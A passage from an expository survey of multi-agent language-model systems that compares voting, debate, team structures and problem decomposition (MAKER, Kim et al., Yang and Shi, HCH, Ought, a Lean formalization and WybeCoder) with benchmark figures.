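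Starting earlier helps because a step that is hard in isolation may be easy as part of a sequence. With 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right only 50% of the time when the sequence began there. It got the step right 74% of the time when the sequence began one step earlier, and every time when it began two steps earlier. When a sequence that began one step earlier went wrong, the error was almost always in the first move. The software discards sequences with that error because they contradict the move it has already accepted, so nearly all the remaining votes should be right. Planning ahead can also expose a mistake directly, if a wrong position leads to an impossible move later.

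The table gives the success rates for the method without voting, with voting alone, and with lookahead.

| Model | Pieces a side | Moves | One answer per step | Voting, lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
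| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 nearly always succeeded with 14 or 16 pieces a side but never with 15 or 17. This suggests that certain boards happen to contain a step that GPT-5.2 usually gets wrong, since its success rate would fall steadily if the length of the task were the main problem.

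LEAD uses many more tokens than voting alone. With 13 pieces a side, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD and 1.5 million with voting alone. With 17 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 used 43.5 million with LEAD and 2.1 million with voting alone. The extra tokens don't explain the improvement, though, because using them for more ordinary votes would have favoured the wrong answer on the hard steps.

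Predicting eight moves slightly lowered o4-mini's average accuracy, even though it helped with the hardest steps. A third model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, solved every run with 14 pieces a side using voting alone, and 84% using LEAD. With 16 pieces a side, it solved none using voting alone and 60% using LEAD.

### Models that fail in different places

Which steps were hard depended mostly on the model rather than the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé compared how several models' errors were spread over the 195 steps, and found that the spread differed much more between two models than between two sets of runs by the same model. The type of mistake also differed, as o4-mini tended to lose a red piece and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one.

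This is the best argument from either experiment for combining different models. If one model is wrong on a step 60% of the time and two others are nearly always right, a vote among all three will usually give the right answer, whereas a vote among copies of the first model would not. Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining models for this reason, but LEAD runs one model at a time.

Combining different models may not improve on the best one. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) gave the same pages to three models and kept the codes that a majority reported. On one group of pages, GPT-5-mini made no errors, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed on 7 of 69 runs, and a small Qwen model failed on 30 of 70. A vote could not have improved on GPT-5-mini there, and would have done worse whenever the other two made the same mistake.

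Agents can also correct one another without voting. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, analyse networks in which some agents judge single claims, such as the steps of a proof, and others check whether groups of claims fit together. Their analysis adapts the mathematics of error-correcting codes, which recover lost parts of a message from the parts that arrive. If a check on two proof steps passes, both are correct. If it fails, at least one is wrong, but it's unclear which until another agent confirms that one of them is correct.

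In their model, an agent can decline to answer, a check can time out and a message can get lost. They establish a recovery threshold that depends on each of these failures separately. They also show how a small group of claims can remain unsettled no matter how many rounds of messages the agents exchange, because each claim can be settled only after another in the same group. Adding a few checks that connect the group to other claims can allow the agents to settle it.

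The theory assumes that every answer that arrives is correct. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik say that it does not cover confidently wrong answers or correlated failures. It therefore suits systems with sound checkers, such as programs that verify formal proofs, but not a model that confidently leaves out a red piece.

### Execution and insight

Meyerson and colleagues separate execution (following a plan) from insight (coming up with one). MAKER is strong evidence that a fairly small model can execute a known plan through an extremely long task if its most common answer at every step is the right one. Many human tasks are also long and allow few mistakes, so a general intelligence would need this kind of reliability. The experiment suggests that achieving it doesn't require a larger model.

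The same voting mechanism is poorly suited to insight, because a valuable idea is often one a model rarely has. Suppose a model finds the key to a proof in one attempt out of 20 and proposes the same plausible dead end in the other 19. If an idea needs a three-vote lead to win, the good one would win about one time in 6,900. To use such ideas, a system needs a way to recognise them, such as a test or a proof checker. Votes on plans are also harder to count, because two good plans may use quite different words.

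Meyerson and colleagues have made a small start on this with a more general version of MAKER, in which some agents propose ways to split a problem in two and others vote on the proposals. With enough votes, it multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers correctly every time and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers. This is an easy test of splitting up problems, since schoolchildren learn a standard way to break multiplication into steps. Meyerson and colleagues say it is an open question whether some important problems have no suitable division into small steps, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

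## Teams of models compared with one model at equal cost

Voting on every small step works when a model is usually right and its mistakes are random. Most work doesn't come in steps that software can check and count, so people usually combine models on whole tasks. Several models may answer the same question, discuss it, or take different parts of a job. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what one model could have done with the same budget.

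### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group of voters is more reliable than one voter. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. Five voters reach the right answer if at least three of them are right, which has probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the probabilities of exactly three, four and five right votes. If p is 0.7, they are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the group is right 84% of the time. If p is 0.4, the group is right 32% of the time, less often than a single voter.

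| Voters | Group accuracy if each is right 70% of the time | Group accuracy if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2% |

Under Condorcet's theorem, a group's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows if each member's probability of being correct is above one half, and 0% if that probability is below one half.

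### Voters who make the same mistakes

Independence matters more than the number of voters. If n voters each have the same variance and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of one voter. Independent voters would have 1/n. A correlated group is therefore worth as many independent voters as

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Survey statisticians use this formula, which Leslie Kish published in 1965, because people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers.

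| Correlation r | 10 voters are worth | 100 voters are worth | Limit for very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The limit is 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a million voters are worth only two.

Saying that a group of correlated voters is "worth two" independent ones describes how much the average vote varies, which isn't quite the same as how often the majority is right. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a simple model of shared mistakes in which all the voters cast one common vote with probability r and otherwise vote independently. If r is 0.5 and 101 voters are each right 70% of the time, the group is right 70% of the time when it casts a common vote and practically always when its members vote independently,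 or 85% overall. Two independent voters who toss a coin to settle disagreements would be right only 70% of the time. So correlated voting can still help, but in this example no number of extra voters would raise the group above 85%.

### Thirty copies in a debate

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much independent evidence teams of language models provide. The title refers to a finding, published by the French engineer Max Ringelmann in 1913, that people pulling on a rope together pull with less total force than the sum of their individual pulls.

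Their law lets the correlation change with the size of the team, by setting r = c × n^(−β). The effective team size is then

n/(1 + c(n − 1)n^(−β))

If β is 0, the correlation stays the same as the team grows, and the effective size can't exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. At β = 0.25, for example, a large team needs 16 times as many agents to double its effective size. The effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents only if β is at least 1.

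Bertalanič and Fortuna ran teams of 1 to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on MMLU-Hard (724 difficult multiple-choice questions), GSM-Hard (1,017 arithmetic word problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). Each copy answered alone, then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, each copy received the other copies' answers before revising. In one control it received only its own previous answer, and in another it received answers to unrelated questions.

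They measured effective size mainly by the variety of answers. The effective size is 1 if all agents agree and 2 if they split evenly between two answers. In debates, β was close to zero on all three sets, and effective size levelled off at about 1.2 on the multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on the arithmetic problems. Thirty agents that didn't see one another's answers had an effective size of about six on the arithmetic problems.

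These figures alone don't show that debate does harm, because agreement is not a fault if everyone agrees on the right answer. On MMLU-Hard, the copies agreed almost completely before exchanging anything, with a correlation of 0.97. On GSM-Hard, much of the variety consisted of different wrong numbers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna scored answers only as right or wrong, the effective size reached a ceiling on that set whether or not the agents debated.

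Agents' accuracy rose by up to 18 points when they reconsidered an answer, but seeing other agents' answers instead of their own changed it by at most 3 points. On the arithmetic problems, unrelated answers helped about as much. Most of the benefit that people attribute to debate therefore came from reconsidering, which a single agent can do by itself.

A simple model explains why discussion removes variety so quickly. Suppose that most agents already agree, and that each agreeing peer has a 10% chance of persuading an agent that disagrees. An agent that sees k agreeing peers in each of t rounds has a 0.9^(kt) chance of keeping its answer. With 29 peers, this chance is under 5% after one round. Only the product of k and t matters, so two peers for six rounds have the same effect as twelve peers for one.

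The law fitted all 44 combinations of model, task and condition with an R² above 0.99, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the law predicts effective size divided by actual size. That ratio falls steeply in any team with a low ceiling, and many smooth curves would fit it. A better test fitted the law to teams of up to five agents and used it to predict larger ones. The average error was at most 12% for three families of open models. Most experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with some checks on a 32-billion-parameter model and Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. Of the changes tested, only mixing different models raised the ceiling.

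### Different models in one team

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested mixed teams more thoroughly. They used three open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and seven sets of questions on arithmetic, logic, medicine and common sense. Teams had 2 to 16 agents, which either voted once or debated for four rounds. Some teams combined different models, some combined different personas in the prompts (such as a careful logician or an expert mathematician), and some combined both.

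The table shows how many voting agents each kind of team needed to match 16 identical ones.

| Team | Agents needed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 16 | 65.3% |
| One model, different personas | 8 | 65.4% |
| Different models, no personas | 4 | 67.3% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 67.7% |

Debate gave similar results. Two diverse agents scored 67.9%, while sixteen identical agents scored 65.5%. Larger diverse teams did better, reaching 76.9% by voting.

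These figures are good evidence against adding more copies of one model. They don't show that a mixed team beats its best member, because the 65.3% is an average over three single-model teams, one for each model. If one model is much stronger than the others, a team of that model alone might have matched the mixed team. Two agents cost less than sixteen, but an engineer who has all three models would try the best one first.

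Only some kinds of variety help, also. Yang and colleagues convert each agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then use these lists to estimate how many distinct lines of reasoning a team contains. On a set of school science questions, the most diverse voting teams averaged 1.52 distinct lines, compared with 1.20 for identical agents, and accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.5%. But in debates on the same questions, personas alone raised the number of lines from 1.20 to 1.35 and accuracy fell slightly. Variety helps when agents support the right answer with separate arguments, but among agents that are wrong it may only add different errors.

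A smaller test of two OpenAI models on logic questions gave mixed results. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy in diverse debates fell from 51% with two agents to 43% with sixteen. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 0–6% without personas to 35–55% with them. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-5-mini's near-zero scores therefore suggest that something other than reasoning was going wrong, such as the answer format, and that the personas happened to fix it.

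### When to spread a budget

Liu and colleagues compare a vote among many cheap agents with one agent that thinks for longer, by how fast each improves as the budget grows. They consider questions with two possible answers and agents that are only slightly better than chance.

Suppose that giving one agent k times as much computation multiplies its margin over chance by k^β. (This β is unrelated to the one in the Ringelmann law.) If β is 0.2, then 32 times the computation doubles the margin, since 32^0.2 = 2. Where chance is 50%, an agent that was right 55% of the time would then be right 60% of the time.

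The alternative is to spread the budget over many agents in a tree. Agents vote in groups of b, each group sends its majority answer to the next level, and so on up to a single decision. One level of voting multiplies a small margin by

α = γ(r + (1 − r)g)

Here r is the correlation between voters in a group, and g is the gain from a vote among independent voters. The gain g is 1.5 for groups of three and 1.875 for groups of five. The factor γ accounts for messages that the recipient misreads. If 5% of votes arrive reversed, γ is 0.9.

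If α is below 1, each level shrinks the margin, and a deep tree ends up no better than a coin toss. If α is above 1, the margin grows with the number of agents to the power s, where s = log α/log b. Splitting the budget among many agents works better than spending it all on one model when s is greater than β. The table gives values for groups of five with 5% of votes reversed.

| Correlation r | Gain per level (α) | Growth exponent (s) | Accuracy after many levels |
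|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.53 | 0.26 | 98.6% |
| 0.6 | 1.22 | 0.12 | 92.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | Below 0 | 50% |

When β is 0.2, giving one agent 32 times the computation doubles its margin. Using 32 times as many agents in a tree multiplies the margin by 2.5 if the correlation is 0.2 but by only 1.5 if it is 0.6, so the tree does better in the first case and worse in the second. Even with perfect messages and no correlation, the tree's exponent s stays below one half, so its majority-vote margin grows more slowly than that of any single model whose margin grows faster than the square root of its budget.

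Messages also use part of the budget. When spreading the budget over several agents helps, the best amount of computation per agent is β/(s − β) times the amount its messages use, or about three times in the example with a correlation of 0.2. Very small agents would use most of the budget on messages.

The last column of the table matters for strong agents because a tree that settles at 92% will do worse than agents that are right 95% of the time. Misread messages add new errors at every level. A central reader that sees every message would avoid these repeated losses, and Liu and colleagues prove that a tree can't beat it in principle. But one model's context window can't hold messages from thousands of agents, so a tree is used instead. A chain is worse than either if its members only pass on what they received. At γ = 0.95, ten handoffs leave 60% of the original margin.

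Liu and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations that follow its assumptions, and they didn't measure β, γ and r together for any real team. The theory is useful mainly for showing which quantities matter. Splitting a budget among several agents makes sense when longer thinking has almost stopped helping a single agent, the agents make different mistakes, and they need little communication with each other.

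### Five structures and six kinds of work

Unlike voters, who all answer the same question, agents in a team usually divide the work, search for information and use tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) is the broadest comparison of such teams with single agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in five structures. One older model was no longer available for two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

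| Structure | How it works | Average success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Agents work alone and software joins their outputs | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | Agents discuss the task in rounds until they agree | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs agents that can also message each other | 45.2% | 44.3 |

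On average, teams gained almost nothing, but the results varied widely between tasks, as the next table shows. Percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +80.8%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | +57% |
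| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | −70.0% |

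Kim and colleagues gave all the systems the same tools and prompts and matched their budgets at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. However, the matching was loose. A single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as a centralised team, with a nearly equal success rate, so the teams must have used far more tokens in total. Their losses to a single agent are therefore more convincing than they would be with equal budgets, and their gains are less convincing.

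### Why analysis gained and planning lost

A financial question often has parts that agents can research at the same time. In the centralised teams, one agent looked at news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent working through the same sources one after another tended to cover each too thinly. All three developers' models gained, from 70% for OpenAI's to 164% for Google's, so the gain probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one model.

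The gap of 28 percentage points is the best result for teams in the comparison and too large to dismiss, but some of it may come from the extra tokens. The five structures don't include a single agent that had to keep going through the sources for four times as many turns, which might have closed part of the gap.

In PlanCraft, an agent makes objects in the game Minecraft from a limited stock of materials. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the stock and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can see the stock, so only the third agent had useful work, and the others produced messages that took up the budget. Dividing the work does more harm on longer plans, because each move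 changes what is possible next and an agent that sees only part of the plan can't take that into account.

Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark for complexity. Finance Agent and PlanCraft scored almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.42, but they differed in whether the parts of the task depended on one another.

### The 45% threshold

A team can correct some of a single agent's failures, but it can also spoil some of the agent's successes. Suppose the team corrects 20% of failures and spoils 25% of successes. On a task where a single agent succeeds 20% of the time, the team gains 16 percentage points and loses 5. Where a single agent succeeds 80% of the time, the team gains 4 points and loses 20. The two effects cancel out when the single agent succeeds about 44% of the time.

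Those rates are invented, but Kim and colleagues found a similar crossing point in their data. They fitted a regression that predicts a system's success from properties of the model, the task and the team. A larger team slightly raises predicted success (a coefficient of 0.040), but this is offset on tasks that a single agent already does well (−0.236). The two terms cancel where the single agent scores about 45%.

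The exact figure is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be much higher or lower. Results from the same benchmark also tend to resemble each other, and when Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the second coefficient was no longer statistically significant. The most robust result was that every kind of system does better on tasks that a single agent does well, which doesn't help much in deciding whether to use a team. The benchmarks also don't all follow the rule. On Workbench, a decentralised team did better than a single agent even though the single agent scored 63%.

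It is plausible that teams tend to help less when a single agent is usually right, because they have fewer errors to correct. All nine models came out in 2025 or earlier. If this tendency holds, teams will be worth their cost on fewer tasks as models improve, unless people also give the models harder tasks.

### Errors with and without a checker

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2 times in independent teams, 7.8 times in decentralised teams, whose members question one another, and 4.4 times in centralised teams. In an independent team, the software joins the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so one agent's mistake goes straight into the result. In a centralised team, the orchestrator reads each agent's report before using it and can notice a contradiction or a missing fact.

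These numbers are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' records. They don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% for single agents. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents, so a checker removed most of the harm of the independent structure but didn't make teams more reliable than one agent on average. In the regression, the error figures by themselves had no significant effect on success.

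Checking reduced omissions more than it reduced accumulated numerical errors. Single agents left out a necessary fact in 16–25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised teams. Accumulated numerical errors fell from 21–24% to 18%. Hybrid teams had more numerical errors than single agents, and in 12% of cases their members misread messages or interfered with each other.

### What the regression can predict

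The regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning that it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting. An equation with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the measurements of messages, overhead, redundancy and errors added almost nothing. One reason is that Kim and colleagues used a single value per structure for each of these measurements on all six benchmarks, so the values contain little information beyond which structure was used.

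The equation is better at ranking structures than at predicting scores. It picked the best structure for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for random choice. But the fitting had included other results from the same benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, the equation predicted its success rates poorly.

The equation is not a dependable guide for a new kind of task, because it draws on 260 configurations but only six kinds of work, and the kind of work matters most. The contrast between Finance Agent and PlanCraft deserves more weight than any of the coefficients, because the agents' records show how it came about. An engineer doesn't need the equation to ask whether the parts of a new task depend on each other.

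### Larger teams and mixed teams

The amount of coordination a team needs grows faster than the team. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns rises roughly with the number of agents to the power 1.7. This would mean about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with 7 for a single agent. With a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has very little left for its own reasoning.

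Accuracy can fall as a team grows, even though the larger team uses more tokens. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), one to eight copies of a model discussed exam questions in turn, with each copy reading everything said so far. The total number of tokens grew with the square of the team's size. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did worse in teams than alone. Models with 70 or 72 billion often improved at first as the team grew, then declined. On abstract algebra, eight copies of Llama-3.1-70B did much worse than one.

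To test whether long conversations made larger teams less accurate, Li and colleagues added meaningless text so that every team read the same amount. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on abstract algebra still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. They conclude that the decline comes from poor coordination, such as repeated points and conflicting lines of reasoning. That explanation is likely, but each subject had only 17 questions, asked three times each, so the fall from 73% to 65% is a difference of four answers.

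Mixing models helped less on web research than on Yang and colleagues' exam questions. In 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that centralised ones scored on average 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model, while decentralised ones scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. In one exception, a weaker Anthropic model directed stronger ones and the team scored 42%, compared with 32% when every member was strong. In general, having strong models do the work mattered more than having a strong model in charge.

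### Teams that serve customers

None of the six benchmarks involves another person. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested teams in October 2026 on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The language model GPT-5.2 played the customer, who gave information bit by bit and sometimes asked for things the company's policy forbade. In the telephone tasks, the customer also had to change settings on a device.

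The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the company's database and another that advised on policy, all copies of one model. Yang and Shi let the team write at most four times as many tokens per conversation as a single agent typically needed, counting hidden reasoning and internal messages. This limit is stricter than the one Kim and colleagues used, but still generous to the team.

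The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic checks, and about equally well in the other. The weighted average loss was 28 points. In the two combinations with single-agent scores clearly below 45%, where Kim and colleagues' rule predicts a gain, success fell from 33% to 19% and from 34% to 12%. The largest loss was on the telephone tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, which succeeded 91% of the time alone and 11% as a team. More than two-thirds of those team conversations ended because the budget ran out. When Yang and Shi removed the limit for three combinations, the team at best equalled the single agent and wrote 5.5 times as many tokens.

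A flaw in the team's design weakens these results. The orchestrator planned changes to the database without seeing descriptions of the available tools. The database agent carried out only about a quarter of its orders exactly as written, and refused or redirected 41%. In a small trial where the orchestrator saw the descriptions, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders exactly, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the full experiment with this change. A better-designed team would probably have lost by less. Still, a single agent can't have this problem, because the same agent plans the change and makes it.

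Yang and Shi's result also casts doubt on some of the support for the 45% rule. Kim and colleagues had checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with only 20 tasks each, and in 15 it correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent. If a single agent happens to do badly on those tasks, its score is more likely to fall below 45% and the team is more likely to look better by comparison. Yang and Shi prove that this can make teams appear to help less as single-agent success rises, even when the two are unrelated. When they avoided this problem by judging each model's ability on the other two companies' tasks, they could no longer tell whether stronger models gained less from teams.

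The one favourable result came from GPT-5-nano on the airline tasks, where the single agent scored 43%, close to the threshold. The team won by 10 points with GPT-4.1 as the customer, but by under 3 points with GPT-5.2, a lead that could easily have been chance. The agents, tools and company policy were the same in both tests, so whether a team looks worthwhile can depend on how the customer behaves.

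## Dividing problems that need insight

The teams in the previous section mostly used divisions of labour planned in advance. An engineer can assign the news, the company filings and the operations to three agents because people already know what a financial analysis contains. When nobody has solved a problem, it isn't yet clear what its parts are. Before language models were good enough to try, researchers asked whether limited workers could still solve such problems, and they first tested the idea on people.

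### A person who consults copies of themselves

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an imaginary procedure in which a person has a short time to answer a question and can ask copies of themselves smaller questions. Each copy has the same time limit and can consult further copies.

Suppose everyone works for ten minutes and asks ten questions, and the tree has three levels below the first person. It then contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 workers, who do about 185 hours of work in total. Each worker sees only one question and the answers to its parts. Christiano proposed the procedure as a target for training AI systems, partly because every step is one a person might take.

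Ought, a non-profit research organisation founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, used the name "factored cognition" for the idea that people can break complicated thinking into small, mostly independent tasks. Some questions are easy to divide, such as "Is this ten-step proof correct?", which becomes ten questions about single steps. "Find a proof" is much harder to divide, because the first person has only ten minutes to think of sub-questions worth asking. They can ask a copy how to begin, but the copy also has only ten minutes. The best reply is that the copies in the tree can use their combined 185 hours to try many beginnings and report which ones failed, so nobody has to choose the right one at the start.

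### Ought's experiments

In a set of experiments called relay programming, programmers took turns on a puzzle. Each worked for about ten minutes, then left the code and notes for the next person, who had not seen the problem before. Teams solved some of the puzzles this way, but the experiments were exploratory and don't show whether one programmer with the same total time would have done better.

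*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes a later experiment that tested whether people could check an argument without seeing all of it. The arguments used smaller claims and quotations to support claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step without seeing the review or the other steps. If an argument leads to a false conclusion, at least one step must be bad, and someone might notice that step without knowing the rest.

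Participants caught some of the invalid arguments but disagreed a lot about which steps were sound. Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments of a few steps, and expected larger trees, more kinds of evidence and better guidelines to improve it. Disagreement does so much damage because an argument passes only if every step does. If people recognise a sound step 80% of the time, a valid five-step argument passes only 33% of the time.

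Ought later replaced the people with language models. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues wrote programs that divided questions about scientific papers among many model calls. The models did the small tasks, while a person who could see the whole program decided how to divide the work. That person looked for the step that was failing and divided it further or gave it more context. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%.

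None of these experiments shows that limited workers can have an idea that nobody has had before. Checking an argument is easier than finding one, and the programming puzzles had known solutions.

### Two views of insight

One view is that insight is a long chain of small steps and checks. A mathematician who has a sudden idea has usually spent weeks trying things, working out why they failed and changing one detail at a time. The idea feels like a leap because most of those steps were quick and the mathematician has forgotten them. On this view, separate workers could take the steps if they recorded what they learned from each one.

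The other view is that insight needs a lot of knowledge held together in one context. People notice that a fact is relevant only if they are also thinking about what it is relevant to. Suppose a project has turned up 1,000 facts, each known to a different worker, and two of them together give the solution. Nobody sees the connection. The workers could compare every pair, but there are 499,500 pairs, and if the solution needed three facts, there would be 166 million groups to check. An expert who has absorbed all the facts often doesn't have to search like that, because the right combination comes to mind.

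This second view needs some adjustment for language models, because copies of a model share their weights. A worker that sees only one small question can still draw on most of mathematics. The only knowledge it can be missing is what was learned during the project, such as which approaches failed and why. The same loss of shared context hurt some of the teams in the previous section.

### Choosing where to cut a known proof

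*A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (Miller, 2026) contains the most detailed record of who decided how to divide the problem. Miller directed AI agents that translated an already known proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Vlasov equation describes how a very large cloud of particles moves under the forces the particles exert on one another. The mathematician Roland Dobrushin derived it from Newton's laws for cases where those forces vary smoothly.

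Miller wrote none of the Lean proofs. He worked with Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7 and later Opus 4.8, which passed routine tasks to agents running a smaller model. They stated each theorem without a proof, split it into smaller unproved statements, and kept splitting until an agent could prove each piece. At most 24 statements were unproved at once. The main theorems took about a week and the whole project about a month.

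The agents could prove a well-specified piece and split one that was too large. But Miller found that they did not supply the judgement about where to divide the problem, which of several equivalent routes Lean's library could support, or when to give up on a route. In his July 2026 paper, he limits this finding to the systems he used and expects such judgement to be among the things that improve fastest.

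The stability theorem is his best example. By this theorem, two clouds that start a distance d apart are at most d × e^(Ct) apart after time t, where C depends on how sharply the force varies. The distance between two clouds is like the effort needed to reshape one heap of sand into another. Each possible plan for moving the sand takes some effort, and the distance is the greatest lower bound on those efforts.

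Mathematicians can also define the same distance using test functions. With that definition, the proof seemed to need a plan with exactly the lowest cost, and the library had no theorem guaranteeing that one exists. Miller sent the agent back to Dobrushin's own formulation, which starts from any plan for the two initial clouds and follows the matched particles as they move. The plan's cost grows by a factor of at most e^(Ct). Because this is true of every plan, it is also true of the greatest lower bound on their costs, so the proof doesn't need a plan that achieves that bound.

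This example supports the view that insight needs knowledge held together, since the solution came from connecting a gap in the library with the wording of the original paper. But the agent probably had access to both, so access alone was not enough. Another part of the project looks more like a chain of steps and checks. To prove that the two definitions of distance agree, Miller first assigned an approach that ran into technical trouble, then one that didn't fit the library. The third worked, and the agent completed it in about 25 rounds of changes. Miller didn't know in advance which approach would succeed either.

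The record covers one project, reported by the person who directed it, and the project was not repeated without him. It shows that his judgement helped at those points, but not that the agents would never have got past them alone.

The project also revealed a weakness in checking pieces separately. In an early version, one definition used a symbol whose meaning had changed in the library. As a result, a condition that should have applied to a large class of functions applied only to the zero function, and statements that relied on it became trivially true. Lean accepted the proofs because they were correct for the statements as written. Miller found the error by reading the definition.

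### Separate provers for one program

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Christiano's tree, because many of its agents see only one piece of the problem. In *WybeCoder*, a language model writes a program together with a proof that the program does what it should. For each loop, the model has to supply invariants, statements that stay true every time the loop repeats. When a program sorts a list, for example, an invariant might be that the first i items are already in order.

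Software turns the program and its invariants into a list of separate statements to prove. An automatic solver proves the easy ones, and each remaining one goes to its own agent. If an agent decides its statement can't be proved, it asks for a change to the program or the invariants. The system makes the change and keeps the finished proofs that still apply. The choice of invariants therefore largely determines how the problem is divided, and a failure on one piece can lead to a better division.

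Gloeckle and colleagues compared this system with a single agent that writes everything itself and revises it after each error message. The single agent had up to 16 independent attempts of 32 turns each, or 512 turns per problem. The divided system could use up to 128 agents with 8 turns each, or 1,024 turns. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks.

| Model | Verina, single agents | Verina, divided | Clever-Loom, single agents | Clever-Loom, divided |
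|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |

On problems of this size, three of the four models did better with everything in one context, even though the divided system could take up to twice as many turns. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with the work divided.

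The divided system did make better use of a very large budget of model calls. With GPT-5 on Clever-Loom, continuing to run one copy of the system helped more than starting a second, independent copy until about 1,200 calls. For single agents, starting a second one became the better choice after 22 calls. A single agent that is stuck tends to stay stuck, so a fresh start soon helps more than another revision, while the divided system keeps its finished proofs and can work on the rest. This is what we would expect if insight is a chain of steps, though a system can keep improving for longer without solving more problems.

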